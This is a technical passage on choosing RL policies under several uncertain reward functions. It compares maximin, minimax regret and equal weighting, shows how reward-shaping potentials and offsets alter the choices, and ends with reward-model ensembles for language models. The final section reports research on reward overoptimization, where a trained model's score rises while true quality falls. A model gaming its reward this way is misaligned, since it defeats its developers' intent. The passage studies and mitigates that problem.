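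No set of offsets can make maximin select a policy that is not weakly efficient. If π is such a policy, some policy π' has a higher return than π under every hypothesis. This remains true after shaping, because each offset changes both returns by the same amount. Under the hypothesis where π' has its lowest shaped return, π returns even less, so the lowest return of π is below that of π'. (With infinitely many hypotheses, there may be no lowest return, and the two policies could tie.) In the grid example, a policy that returned 85 under both hypotheses could never be the maximin choice, because A returns 5 points more under each.

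The potentials that select a given policy can look natural. As we saw, a good potential works as a first guess of the action values, and the values of the policy a robot already follows are an obvious first guess. If engineers shape each hypothesis with those values, the average start potential under hypothesis i equals the existing policy's return under that hypothesis. The existing policy then becomes a maximin choice, provided it is weakly efficient.

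*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) proves that potential shaping does not change the set of Pareto-optimal policies for an agent with several reward functions. Potentials can therefore change only which Pareto-optimal policy maximin selects. This limits the harm only slightly, because the set usually contains an optimal policy for every candidate reward function and many compromises between them.

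Weak efficiency is also a rather low bar. Suppose a fourth policy, W, returns 90 and 80, and the agent can't randomize. No policy beats W under both hypotheses, since A only equals it under hypothesis 1. With c = 10, W and A both have a lowest return of 90, so maximin is indifferent between them, although A is 10 points better under hypothesis 2 and no worse under hypothesis 1. For this reason Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, advises using max-min methods "with extreme care, if at all". His remedy adds a small multiple ε of the sum to the minimum:

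choose π to maximize min_i [J_i(π) − r_i] + ε Σ_i [J_i(π) − r_i].

The second term breaks the tie in favour of A. The numbers r_i form a *reference point*, which in Wierzbicki's method consists of the levels a decision maker would like to reach on each objective.

Subtracting r_i from an objective is the same as giving a hypothesis an offset of −r_i, so this formula has, by design, the same sensitivity as maximin. If the reference point is unattainable, the method finds outcomes that come close to it on all objectives. If it is attainable with room for improvement, the method improves on it on all objectives, and if it is efficient, the method returns exactly that outcome. Wierzbicki compares the software to a perfect staff that works out the details of whatever targets the boss sets. He proves that every efficient outcome whose trade-offs stay within a set bound has a reference point that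 selects it. He adds that the selected outcome changes continuously with the reference point, except where the set of such outcomes has gaps.

A related method by Pascoletti and Serafini dates from 1984. *A novel multiobjective evolutionary algorithm based on decomposition and multi-reference points strategy* (2021) gives the method's central theorem, which closely resembles the proof above. Setting the reference point equal to the outcomes of a Pareto-optimal solution makes that solution optimal with a score of zero. Every solution the method finds is also at least weakly Pareto-optimal. Wierzbicki's earlier working paper, *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, also shows how to work backwards from a choice to weights, as we did with 2/3 and 1/7. His formula gives the weights implied by the reference point under a smoother scoring rule.

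In that field, the choice is meant to depend on the reference point, because users set the reference point to express what they want. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) still warns that the reference point strongly affects an algorithm's performance and needs to be chosen carefully. An offset in a reward hypothesis plays the same role as a reference point, but possibly nobody chose it as a target.

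Qiu and colleagues prove a counterpart in which the objectives have weights instead of offsets. Their rule multiplies a policy's shortfall from the best value on each objective by a positive weight, then selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. As the weights vary, the rule selects all the weakly Pareto-optimal policies and no others. Positive scaling, the other change that preserves a hypothesis's ranking of policies, can also change a maximin choice. Multiplying the returns under hypothesis 2 by 1.3 raises E's return from 70 to 91, and E replaces A as the maximin choice.

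Only the differences between offsets affect the maximin choice. Adding 10 to every offset raises every policy's lowest return by 10, so the choice stays the same. With two hypotheses, the choice therefore depends on one difference, c in the grid example, and with k hypotheses it depends on k − 1. Shifting every coordinate of a reference point by the same amount gives a line of reference points that all lead to the same choice. This fits a 2010 result. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) describes it as showing that, for given weights, a whole family of reference points generates the same solution.

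### Very low and very high offsets

When c is −35 or less, no policy returns more under hypothesis 2 than under hypothesis 1. The lowest return of every policy is then its return under hypothesis 2, and maximin simply optimizes that hypothesis. We can say that hypothesis 2 *dictates* the choice. In general, hypothesis j dictates if

J_j(π) + b_j ≤ J_i(π) + b_i for every policy π and every other hypothesis i,

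where b_i is the offset of hypothesis i. Since returns have a highest and a lowest possible value, a low enough offset can make any hypothesis the dictator.

A single hypothesis can determine the maximin choice no matter how many others there are. In an endless task, a thousand reward hypotheses might score each step between 0 and 1, and one more might score each step between −1 and 0. Every policy's return is then at least zero under the thousand and at most zero under the last, so maximin optimizes the last hypothesis and ignores the others, even if they agree with one another. The last hypothesis may score lower only because its author preferred to write rewards as penalties. Adding 1 to each of its rewards, which is potential shaping in an endless task, would put it on the same scale as the rest.

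A very high offset instead keeps a hypothesis from affecting the choice, because the hypothesis never gives any policy its lowest return. In the grid example, this happens to hypothesis 2 when c is 30 or more.

Losing a hypothesis in this way can defeat the purpose of a worst-case rule. Suppose a robot can cross lava or take a detour that returns 15 under both hypotheses. Crossing returns 20 under the first hypothesis, where lava is harmless, and −80 under the second, where it is ruinous. Maximin selects the detour, as its proponents would want. If the second hypothesis contains a potential that raises its returns by 110, crossing returns 30 under it and the detour returns 125. The lowest returns are now 20 for crossing and 15 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava. Crossing is still 95 points worse than the detour under the second hypothesis, but that gap no longer affects the choice.

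### How much worst-case return shaping can cost

Small offsets can do only limited damage to the original worst case. Let m(π) be the lowest return of a policy before shaping and m_b(π) its lowest return afterwards. Suppose that the highest offset, b_high, exceeds the lowest, b_low, by at most δ. Each return changes by at least b_low and at most b_high, so

m(π) + b_low ≤ m_b(π) ≤ m(π) + b_high.

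Write π₀ for the maximin choice before shaping and π_b for the choice afterwards. Then

m(π_b) ≥ m_b(π_b) − b_high ≥ m_b(π₀) − b_high ≥ m(π₀) + b_low − b_high ≥ m(π₀) − δ.

The second step holds because π_b has the highest worst-case return after shaping, and the other steps use the line above. Choosing the policy after shaping therefore lowers the original worst-case return by at most δ.

No smaller bound holds in general. Just above c = 20, an agent that cannot randomize switches from A to E, and its original worst-case return drops from 90 to 70, a loss of 20. Just below c = −30, it switches to B and loses 30. An agent that can randomize loses less in this example. At c = 20, its original worst-case return is about 76.7, a loss of 13.3.

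But the bound covers only the worst case, and the return under a particular hypothesis can fall much further. Suppose one policy returns 100 and 12 under two hypotheses, and another returns 11 and 20. Maximin selects the first, whose lowest return is 12. Lowering both policies' returns under the second hypothesis by 2 reduces the first policy's lowest return to 10, so maximin selects the second policy. The worst-case return under the original rewards falls only from 12 to 11, but if the first hypothesis is right, the agent now earns 11 instead of 100.

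The bound also helps least when shaping is most useful for training. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every return lies between 0 and 100. A potential that estimates the returns well may take any value in that range, so offsets based on such potentials can differ by almost 100 points. A bound of 100 points on the loss is then useless, because no policy could lose more than that anyway.

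Finally, the bound assumes that the unshaped returns are the correct ones. Two teams may have differently shaped versions of the same hypotheses, with no way to tell which version is the original. Each team's choice then loses at most δ when measured by the other team's returns, but the teams can't use the bound to decide which choice is better.

### When the choice stays the same

If every hypothesis contains the same potential function, all the offsets are equal and the maximin choice does not change. For example, an engineer can shape all the hypotheses with one estimate of how fast the battery drains without affecting the choice. The choice also stays the same if the potentials differ but have equal averages over the start states.

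Shaping each hypothesis in the way that suits it best is less safe. Suppose the hypotheses disagree about where the robot should go, and an engineer sets the potential for each to minus the distance to its goal. The offset is then the distance from the start to that goal, so a hypothesis with a goal 40 steps away gets an offset of 40, and one with a goal 5 steps away gets 5. The first hypothesis's returns rise by 35 points relative to the second's, which makes the first less likely to supply the worst case.

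Offsets are also harmless if a single policy is optimal under every hypothesis. No other policy has a higher return under any hypothesis, so none can have a higher lowest return, whatever the offsets are. Other policies may tie with it, though. If one hypothesis gives the lowest return for every policy, then every policy that is optimal under that hypothesis is a maximin choice, however poor it is under the others. But a designer has little need for a worst-case rule when the same policy is optimal under every hypothesis.

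Some researchers remove the offsets before they take the minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), for instance, subtracts a constant for each prompt from every learned reward. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) set the offset to zero "without loss of generality", which they justify by adding a common start state with a potential of zero. This convention is reasonable when a designer adds shaping to a known reward function. But a candidate reward function may already contain a potential, and then the added start state cancels the offset only if the designer knows that potential.

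## Why minimax regret ignores potentials, and when it does not

Minimax regret removes the offsets without anyone having to know them. It also judges a policy by its worst result across the hypotheses, but it measures that result as regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the chosen policy's return. Shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so their difference stays the same.

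### The offset cancels

Let b_i be the offset of hypothesis i, so that shaping turns J_i(π) into J_i(π) + b_i for every policy π. The regret after shaping is

max_π' [J_i(π') + b_i] − [J_i(π) + b_i] = max_π' J_i(π') − J_i(π),

because adding a constant to every return raises the highest one by that constant. Every policy therefore keeps its regret under every hypothesis, and its largest regret stays the same too.

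In the grid example, the best return is 100 under hypothesis 1 and 95 + c under hypothesis 2, and c cancels in every regret.

| Policy | Regret, hypothesis 1 | Regret, hypothesis 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100 − 100 = 0 | (95 + c) − (70 + c) = 25 | 25 |
| A | 100 − 90 = 10 | (95 + c) − (90 + c) = 5 | 10 |
| B | 100 − 60 = 40 | (95 + c) − (95 + c) = 0 | 40 |

An agent that must choose one of the three picks A for every c. If it can randomize, it does better by sometimes picking E. Picking E with probability x and A otherwise gives regrets of 10 − 10x under hypothesis 1 and 5 + 20x under the other, and both are about 8.3 when x is one-sixth. Including B would not help, because with a weight of 2/3 on hypothesis 1, the weighted average regret is about 8.3 for A and E and 26.7 for B, so no mixture can get both regrets below about 8.3. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax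 Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, note that agents generally need to randomize to hedge in this way.

The potentials also cancel state by state. Rigter and colleagues write a policy's regret as a sum over steps, where each term is the optimal value of the current state minus the value of taking the chosen action and then acting optimally. Shaping lowers both values by the potential of that state, so no term changes.

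A very low offset therefore cannot make one hypothesis dictate the choice, and a very high one cannot silence a hypothesis. In the lava example, crossing has a regret of 95 under the ruinous hypothesis, with or without the potential that raised its returns by 110. The detour's largest regret is 5, so minimax regret selects the detour either way. (If the agent can randomize, it crosses the lava one time in twenty, which lowers its largest regret from 5 to 4.75. Maximin without the potential would never cross.)

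*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes selected by an adversary. When the adversary selected for low return instead of high regret, the cheese was typically unreachable in about 80% of the mazes it kept, compared with about 18% of an ordinary sample. The trained policies did badly even in ordinary mazes. An impossible maze has the lowest possible return, but its regret is zero because no policy could have done better. These adversaries chose environments, not reward functions, but a maximin adversary favors a reward hypothesis with a low offset for the same reason.

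### A constant added to a column

The general form of this point dates from the 1950s. In *Games Against Nature* (1951, with a version published in 1954), Milnor studied rules for making decisions without probabilities. Such a decision can be written as a table with a row for each available act and a column for each state of nature. Here the acts are policies and the states are reward hypotheses.

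One of Milnor's axioms, column linearity, requires that adding a constant to every entry in a column leave the ranking of the acts unchanged. Shaping a single hypothesis adds such a constant. The TU Delft lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) call this axiom "bonus invariance", meaning that a bonus or penalty we receive whatever we do should not change our choice. Minimax regret satisfies the axiom. Maximin violates it, as does Hurwicz's rule, which scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst results.

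The axiom is not obviously right for decisions in general. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2007) says the axiom has "little intuitive appeal". For example, someone who will receive a large inheritance if the economy booms may reasonably worry less about losing money in a boom. But nobody receives the offset that a potential adds to a reward hypothesis, so the axiom is easier to defend here than in Milnor's original setting.

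Puppe and Schlag replace it with an independence axiom, following Chernoff's work of 1954. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent's chosen policy or a fixed default policy runs. The default contributes the same amount whichever policy the agent chose, so the coin should not affect how the agent ranks its options. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret satisfies an axiom of this kind and maximin does not. In the grid example, suppose c = 0 and the default returns 100 under hypothesis 1 and 60 under hypothesis 2. With the coin toss, A averages 95 and 75, and B averages 80 and 77.5. The coin toss therefore changes maximin's choice from A to B. It halves every regret, so minimax regret still selects A.

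### The effect of adding an option

Minimax regret fails another of Milnor's axioms, row adjunction, which requires that adding an option not change the ranking of the existing ones. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes this failure as well known. Maximin satisfies the axiom because a policy's lowest return does not depend on which other policies are available.

Adding a risky policy F to the grid example shows the failure. Before shaping, F has a return of 125 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2.

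| Policy | Regrets without F | Largest | Regrets with F | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0, 25 | 25 | 25, 25 | 25 |
| A | 10, 5 | 10 | 35, 5 | 35 |
| B | 40, 0 | 40 | 65, 0 | 65 |
| F | – | – | 0, 95 | 95 |

The agent switches from A to E because of an option it doesn't take. If it can randomize, its probability of choosing E rises from 1/6 to 1.

Adding F raises the best return under hypothesis 1 by 25, which adds 25 to the regret of every existing policy under that hypothesis. A maximin agent would respond in the same way if all its returns under hypothesis 1 fell by 25. So potentials don't affect minimax regret, but a new option can affect it the way a potential affects maximin.

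Adding a new option does not always change the regrets of existing ones. Minimax regret satisfies a weaker axiom, used by Puppe and Schlag, that covers only new options that are never uniquely best under any hypothesis. Such an option, for example a random mixture of existing policies, cannot raise the best return under any hypothesis, so the existing regrets do not change.

A robot's options are all the policies it could follow, so they change whenever an engineer adds a skill, removes a safety lock or opens a door. A robot could change its route after gaining a skill it never uses. That is awkward, but the new skill at least affects what the robot could achieve if hypothesis 1 were right, whereas a potential may have been added only to speed up training.

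### Why demanding both leads to equal weights

Milnor showed that only one rule ignores both potentials and unused options while also meeting three further conditions: it ranks all acts completely and consistently, treats the columns equally, and ranks one act above another if it does better in every column. This rule averages the columns with equal weights.

The proof is short for two hypotheses. Compare A, which returns 90 and 90, with E, which returns 100 and 70. Introduce a policy A⁻ that returns 85 under both hypotheses, so that it has the same total as E. Now subtract 85 from the first column and 70 from the second:

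| Policy | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A⁻ | 85 − 85 = 0 | 85 − 70 = 15 |
| E | 100 − 85 = 15 | 70 − 70 = 0 |

After the subtraction, swapping the columns turns the rows for A⁻ and E into each other, so a rule that treats the columns equally must rank the two policies equally. By column linearity, they also ranked equally before the subtraction. Row adjunction ensures that adding A doesn't change the ranking of A⁻ and E. A is better than A⁻ under both hypotheses, so A ranks above A⁻ and therefore above E. By row adjunction again, A still ranks above E when we remove A⁻.

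The same steps work for any two policies, and the one with the higher total always ranks higher. With more than two hypotheses, we can apply the argument to two columns at a time. The argument stops applying to minimax regret when A is added to the table. Minimax regret ranks A⁻ and E equally when they are the only options, because each has a largest regret of 15. With A available, the best return under hypothesis 2 rises from 85 to 90, so E's largest regret rises to 20 while that of A⁻ stays at 15.

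Equal weighting has its own problem, because its result depends on how we divide up the states. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example in which one option has payoffs of 8 and 2 in two states and another has payoffs of 1 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4, so equal weighting favors the first option. If we split the second state into two states with identical payoffs, the averages become 4 and 5, and equal weighting favors the second option. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), an investor's choice changes when one economic scenario is split according to whether there is life on Mars. That paper rejects equal weighting for this reason and minimax regret because it depends on the available options.

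A list of reward hypotheses can easily contain duplicates, since two teams might contribute differently shaped versions of the same reward function. Weighting the hypotheses equally would then count that function twice. The duplicate doesn't affect minimax regret, because both versions give every policy the same regret. Under maximin, only the version with the lower offset can affect the choice of policy.

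Every rule has at least one of these problems. In *Decision Processes*, a review of the volume that contains Milnor's paper, Suppes (1955) reports that none of the four rules Milnor studied has all the properties Milnor listed. Gustafsson proves a related impossibility result, and adds that minimax regret can fail to prefer an option that is better in one state and equal in the rest. In the grid example without F, a policy that returned 90 and 86 would tie with A, since both would have a largest regret of 10. Such ties are also a flaw of maximin.

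The TU Delft slides favour equal weighting because their author cares most about row adjunction and not at all about duplicate columns. There is a good case for reversing these priorities when the columns are reward hypotheses. Potentials and duplicates can enter a list of hypotheses unnoticed, but designers usually know when they have given an agent new options.

### Regret-based planning for uncertain rewards

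Regan and Boutilier chose minimax regret for uncertain rewards partly because it compares policies only under the same reward function, which is also why potentials cancel.

They also used regret to decide what to ask people. Their program starts with upper and lower bounds on the reward for each state and action, then asks whether a particular reward exceeds the midpoint of its range. It chooses rewards that have wide ranges and matter most to the current policy or to the policy the adversary compares it with. Shaping can push a reward function outside such bounds.

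In 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. More than two-thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it no longer affected the choice of policy. Except at the very start, the method also achieved better worst-case returns than versions that planned with maximin, because its questions were more informative. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, it asked about 12% of the state-action pairs, while a maximin version asked about more than 68%. These results support using regret to choose questions, but the experiments did not vary the potentials, so the advantage did not come from shaping.

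A linear program can compute minimax regret when the list of candidate reward functions is short, the agent may randomize, and we know the best return under each candidate. When the candidates fill a continuous region, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) speeds up the computation by first listing every policy that is optimal for some candidate, since the adversary never needs to compare the agent with any other policy. Shaping individual candidates does not change this list.

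Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a finite list of environments if the agent cannot randomize. The environments may differ in transitions as well as rewards. Their agent prepares several policies and learns which environment is real just before it acts. In their tests, going from one policy to two consistently reduced regret the most. In the grid example without F, an agent that prepared both E and B would have no regret.

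### When potentials do affect regret

When a run ends early, after T steps, its return keeps a shaping term of γ^T Φ(s_T). This term can differ between policies, so it does not cancel in the regret.

In the office robot's three-step task, shaping can change the minimax-regret choice when only the two usual policies, waiting and searching, are compared. Before shaping, waiting has a regret of 5.01 under the cans-only hypothesis and searching has a regret of 0.85 under the quiet-office one, so minimax regret selects searching. Adding a potential of 20 on a high charge under the cans-only hypothesis alone makes waiting the better policy under that hypothesis and gives searching a regret of 2.55. Waiting then has no regret under either hypothesis, so minimax regret selects waiting.

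Shaping can change a policy's regret by at most γ^T times the difference between the highest and lowest final potentials, and not at all if the potential is zero wherever a run stops. Rigter and colleagues' step-by-step formula likewise requires the value of every goal state to be zero. Regret can also change if the shaping term uses a different discount factor from the decision problem.

Some planners save time by comparing each action's immediate reward with the best immediate reward available in the same state, then adding up the shortfalls. Rigter and colleagues found that policies chosen by this *myopic regret* often had high true regret. Potentials can also change myopic regret. The term −Φ(s) cancels because all the actions start from the same state, but γΦ(s') may not cancel because the actions can lead to different states.

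The office robot shows how large the effect can be under the cans-only hypothesis, this time in the endless task.

| Policy | True regret | Myopic regret, no potential | Myopic regret, potential 20 on high charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and recharge | 0 | 3.75 | 56.25 |
| Always wait | 15 | 30 | 0 |

Without the potential, recharging looks slightly wasteful because it earns nothing immediately, while waiting on a low charge earns 1 point. With the potential, every search on a high charge looks 9 points worse than waiting, because it may run the battery down. The ranking reverses although the true regrets haven't changed. A potential can also help. If Φ equals the optimal value of each state, which here is 25 on a high charge and 22.5 on a low one, myopic regret equals true regret. But finding those values requires solving the original problem.

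A designer might divide a policy's return by the best achievable return, instead of subtracting the two, and maximize the lowest ratio. The offset does not cancel here, nor did it in the test that required the expert to achieve 70% of the best return. In the grid example without F, the ratios under hypothesis 2 are (70 + c)/(95 + c) for E and (90 + c)/(95 + c) for A. This rule selects A when c is between −82.5 and 155, E when c is higher, and B when c is lower. Below −95 the best return is negative, and the ratios rank the policies in the wrong order. With c = 0, the rule is still sensitive to the offset, though less so than maximin.

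Changing a reward function can change the minimax regret choice even if the optimal policy stays the same, because the gaps between returns can change. Suppose we replace hypothesis 2 with a function under which B still returns 95 and E still returns 70, but A returns 60. B is still optimal, but A's largest regret rises from 10 to 35, so minimax regret now selects E.

This matters for rewards learned from demonstrations, because an optimal expert's demonstrations do not determine the gaps. Demonstrations by a softmax expert determine them if we know how strongly the expert favours better actions. Noisy comparisons of whole runs also determine the gaps. Neither determines the offset, but minimax regret does not depend on it.

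In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, an environment does not distinguish a proxy from the true goal if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the goal. This definition is enough if the agent will act optimally for the proxy in that environment. But an agent that has to compromise between hypotheses may choose a policy optimal for neither, and then it matters how far that policy falls short of optimal under each.

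The cancellation also assumes that we know the best return exactly. If a training algorithm falls 10 points short of it under hypothesis 1, every computed regret under that hypothesis is 10 points too low. In the grid example without F, an agent that can randomize would then mix A with B, choosing B one time in seven, instead of A with E. A potential can change how close training gets to the best return, so it can also affect the choice.

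A method can also use regret at one stage and compare raw returns at another. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines regret over a set of candidate reward functions in the usual way, but it also says that one policy dominates another if its lowest return under any candidate is at least as high as the other's highest. A therefore dominates a policy that returns 60 under hypothesis 1 and 50 under hypothesis 2. If a potential adds 50 points to returns under hypothesis 2, that policy returns 100 there, which is more than A returns under hypothesis 1, so A no longer dominates it even though both policies' regrets are unchanged.

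### Rescaling a hypothesis

Positive scaling does change regret. Multiplying every reward under hypothesis 2 by k also multiplies every regret under that hypothesis by k. In the grid example without F, E's largest regret becomes 25k, and A's becomes the larger of 10 and 5k. An agent that cannot randomize therefore picks E when k is below 0.4, A when k is between 0.4 and 8, and B when k is above 8. Scoring one hypothesis in cents and the other in euros would change the choice.

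Scaling is a different problem from shaping. An offset changes the level of a hypothesis's returns, while scaling changes how much a point of loss under that hypothesis counts against a point of loss under another. Puppe and Schlag stress that minimax regret still requires comparisons across states, even though it uses only differences within each state. In one of their examples, one act yields 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, and another yields 1 and 10. Minimax regret selects the first act because losing 1 point in the first state is better than losing 10 in the second. If the 10 becomes 19.5, the second act loses only half a point in the second state, and minimax regret selects it instead.

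Choosing the policy whose lowest ratio to the best return is highest avoids the scaling problem, since k cancels, but makes the choice sensitive to potentials again. Expected return, like minimax regret, ignores potentials but depends on scale. Under expected return, doubling the rewards in one hypothesis affects the choice in the same way as doubling that hypothesis's weight relative to the others. Maximin depends on both the scale and the offset. Switching from maximin to minimax regret therefore removes the need for a common zero, but the hypotheses still need a common unit.

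## Worst cases taken per prompt, per replanning point or per step

So far the agent has compared the hypotheses once, by their returns over the whole task, but many cautious agents compare them more often. A robot may recompute its worst-case plan in every state it reaches, and engineers may train a language model on the lowest score that any of several reward models gives each response. The more often the agent takes the minimum, the more of each potential function's values can affect its choice.

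In the table, V_i(s) is a policy's return from state s onwards under hypothesis i, and Φ_i is the potential in that hypothesis.

| When the agent takes the minimum | What it compares across hypotheses | What matters about the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole task | the average of V_i(s₀) | its average at the start, E[Φ_i(s₀)] |
| Once for each start state | V_i(s₀) | its value at each start state |
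| At each replanning point, ignoring past reward | V_i(s) | its value at every state where the agent replans |
| At each step | R_i(s, a, s') | the whole shaping term, γΦ_i(s') − Φ_i(s) |

If all the hypotheses contain the same potential, it has no effect on the choice at any of these levels.

The robot starts half its days in the kitchen and half in the lobby. From either place, a cautious plan returns 10 under both hypotheses, and a bold plan returns 12 under hypothesis 1 and 7 under hypothesis 2, so maximin selects the cautious plan. Suppose hypothesis 2 contains a potential of 5 in the kitchen and −5 in the lobby. The potential averages zero over the two starting places, so an agent that takes one minimum over the whole task still selects the cautious plan everywhere. But from the lobby, the returns under hypothesis 2 rise to 15 for the cautious plan and 12 for the bold one. An agent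 that takes a separate minimum there gets 10 for the cautious plan and 12 for the bold one, so it switches to the bold plan.

Taking separate minima offers more protection, because good results in the kitchen can't make up for a disaster in the lobby. But it can also rule out a policy that is better on average under every hypothesis. Suppose one policy starting from the kitchen returns 10 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, and starting from the lobby returns 0 and 10, while another policy always returns 1. The first policy averages 5 under each hypothesis, but its minimum is 0 in both rooms, so taking separate minima favors the second.

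### A minimum at each step

Suppose a robot can reach a goal by a direct route that earns a reward of 8 or by a two-step route that earns 5 on each step, and γ is 1. Hypothesis 2 is the same reward function shaped by a potential that is 6 at the midpoint and zero at the start and the goal. The reward is then 5 + 6 = 11 for the first step and 5 − 6 = −1 for the second.

| Route | Return, hypothesis 1 | Return, hypothesis 2 | Sum of the lowest reward at each step |
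|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 5 + 5 = 10 | 11 − 1 = 10 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Direct | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Under both hypotheses, the two-step route scores 10 and the direct route scores 8, but an agent that takes the minimum at each step picks the direct route.

When hypotheses differ only by shaping, the best way to continue from any state is the same under all of them. Taking the minimum over returns therefore can't make the agent choose a worse policy, but taking it over single rewards can. If F is the shaping term, the lower of R and R + F is R + min(F, 0). The rule keeps every negative shaping term and drops every positive one, so the terms no longer cancel. In this example, a potential of φ at the midpoint lowers the two-step route's total by |φ| points, so any potential above 2 or below −2 changes the choice.

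Suppose ordinary shaping gives hypothesis 2 a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. A rule that takes the worst case at each step then subtracts a point for every step that takes the robot one unit further away. A detour around a hazard may therefore lose to a more direct route even if both hypotheses rank the detour first.

In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) identify the problem such an agent actually solves. The standard method for planning against a set of reward functions works backwards through the states and finds the worst reward function for each state separately. They prove that this gives the worst case over a larger set, the smallest *rectangular* set that contains the original. A set is rectangular if an adversary can choose the rewards in each state independently. In the example, the adversary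 can combine the start-state rewards of hypothesis 1 with the midpoint rewards of hypothesis 2. Under this hybrid, the two-step route has a total reward of 5 − 1 = 4, and the direct route is better. But the hybrid is not in the original set, and it is not shaping-equivalent to either hypothesis.

Researchers usually assume rectangular sets because they make the computation easier. Gadot and colleagues see no other reason for the assumption, and warn that it could make a self-driving car so cautious that it never approaches its destination. They also show that when only the rewards are uncertain and the set is convex and compact, a policy that depends only on the current state can achieve the best worst-case return over the original set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried both a per-step and a whole-run minimum in their cautious planner.

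Even if the right reward function could change during a run, that would not justify a per-step minimum here. Hypotheses 1 and 2 rank every continuation alike, so a switch from one to the other at the midpoint would not change what anyone wants. The loss of 6 points would still come only from how the rewards were written.

### Replanning

Shaping turns V_i(s) into V'_i(s) = V_i(s) − Φ_i(s), so when an agent replans in state s and ignores past reward, its value under hypothesis i is offset by −Φ_i(s). The offsets change as the agent moves, so a plan that was maximin at the start may no longer be maximin a few steps later.

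The grid example can show how serious this problem can be. Suppose route E starts at junction S and route A starts at junction M. The robot can walk between the junctions in either direction, walking earns no reward, and γ is 1. As before, E returns 100 under hypothesis 1 and 70 under hypothesis 2, and A returns 90 under both. Hypothesis 2 also includes a potential of −25 at M and zero everywhere else.

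| Robot's position | Returns from E | Lowest | Returns from A | Lowest | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 100, 70 | 70 | 90, 90 | 90 | A |
| M | 100, 95 | 95 | 90, 115 | 90 | E |

At S, the robot sets off for M in order to take route A. At M, it replans and turns back to take route E. At S, it replans again and sets off for M. It walks back and forth forever and earns nothing, although each route returns at least 70 under both hypotheses. (If it could randomize, it would take route A on one visit to M in six, so it would eventually get away.)

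The robot reverses its choice because it ignores the 25 points it lost under hypothesis 2 by walking to M. It can avoid this by keeping a running total of its rewards under each hypothesis. At M the totals are 0 and −25, and adding them to the returns in the table gives 100 and 70 for E and 90 and 90 for A, so the robot sticks with A. In general, if G_i is the discounted reward so far under hypothesis i without shaping and G'_i is the same total with shaping, then after t steps

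G'_i + γ^t V'_i(s_t) = G_i + γ^t V_i(s_t) − Φ_i(s₀).

The potential of the current state cancels, and only the potential of the start state remains.

A maximin agent that keeps no running totals can also reverse its plans because of real gains and losses along the way. Potentials add further reversals that reflect no real gain or loss. Under minimax regret, potentials cannot cause reversals because they cancel at every state. At both junctions, the largest regret is 10 for A and 20 for E, so a minimax-regret robot walks to M and takes route A.

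### Ensembles of reward models

A language model that answers a single prompt faces a one-step task. The prompt is the start state, the response is the action, and the run then ends. Developers often train the language model with a *reward model*, a network that scores responses and was itself trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Several reward models form an *ensemble*, and we can treat each one as a reward hypothesis.

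Most reward models of this kind rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₂ to response y₁ on prompt x is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Comparisons of responses to the same prompt x cannot determine a constant C(x) added to all their scores. Adding it is potential shaping with Φ(x) = −C(x) and a potential of zero after the response. Each reward model in an ensemble can have a different C(x).

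Suppose model 1 scores response A 2 points above response B, and model 2 scores B 1 point above A. The table shows how adding 2 to both of model 2's scores affects three ways of combining the two models' scores.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, after adding 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.375 |
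| B, after adding 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Choosing by the mean gives A with either version of model 2. Choosing by the minimum or with the variance penalty gives B with the first version and A with the second. No comparison data could show which version is right, because both predict that a person would prefer B about 73% of the time.

Taking the minimum worked well in an early test. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied cases where a response's score keeps rising while its quality falls. They measured quality with a larger "gold" reward model and used its comparisons to train five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In *worst-case optimization*, a response's reward is the lowest of its five scores. When they used this rule to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses to a prompt, quality did not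 fall, even with a quarter of the comparisons mislabelled. Using the mean score with the same mislabelling did lower quality. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, worst-case optimization also needed a small penalty for moving away from the initial model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

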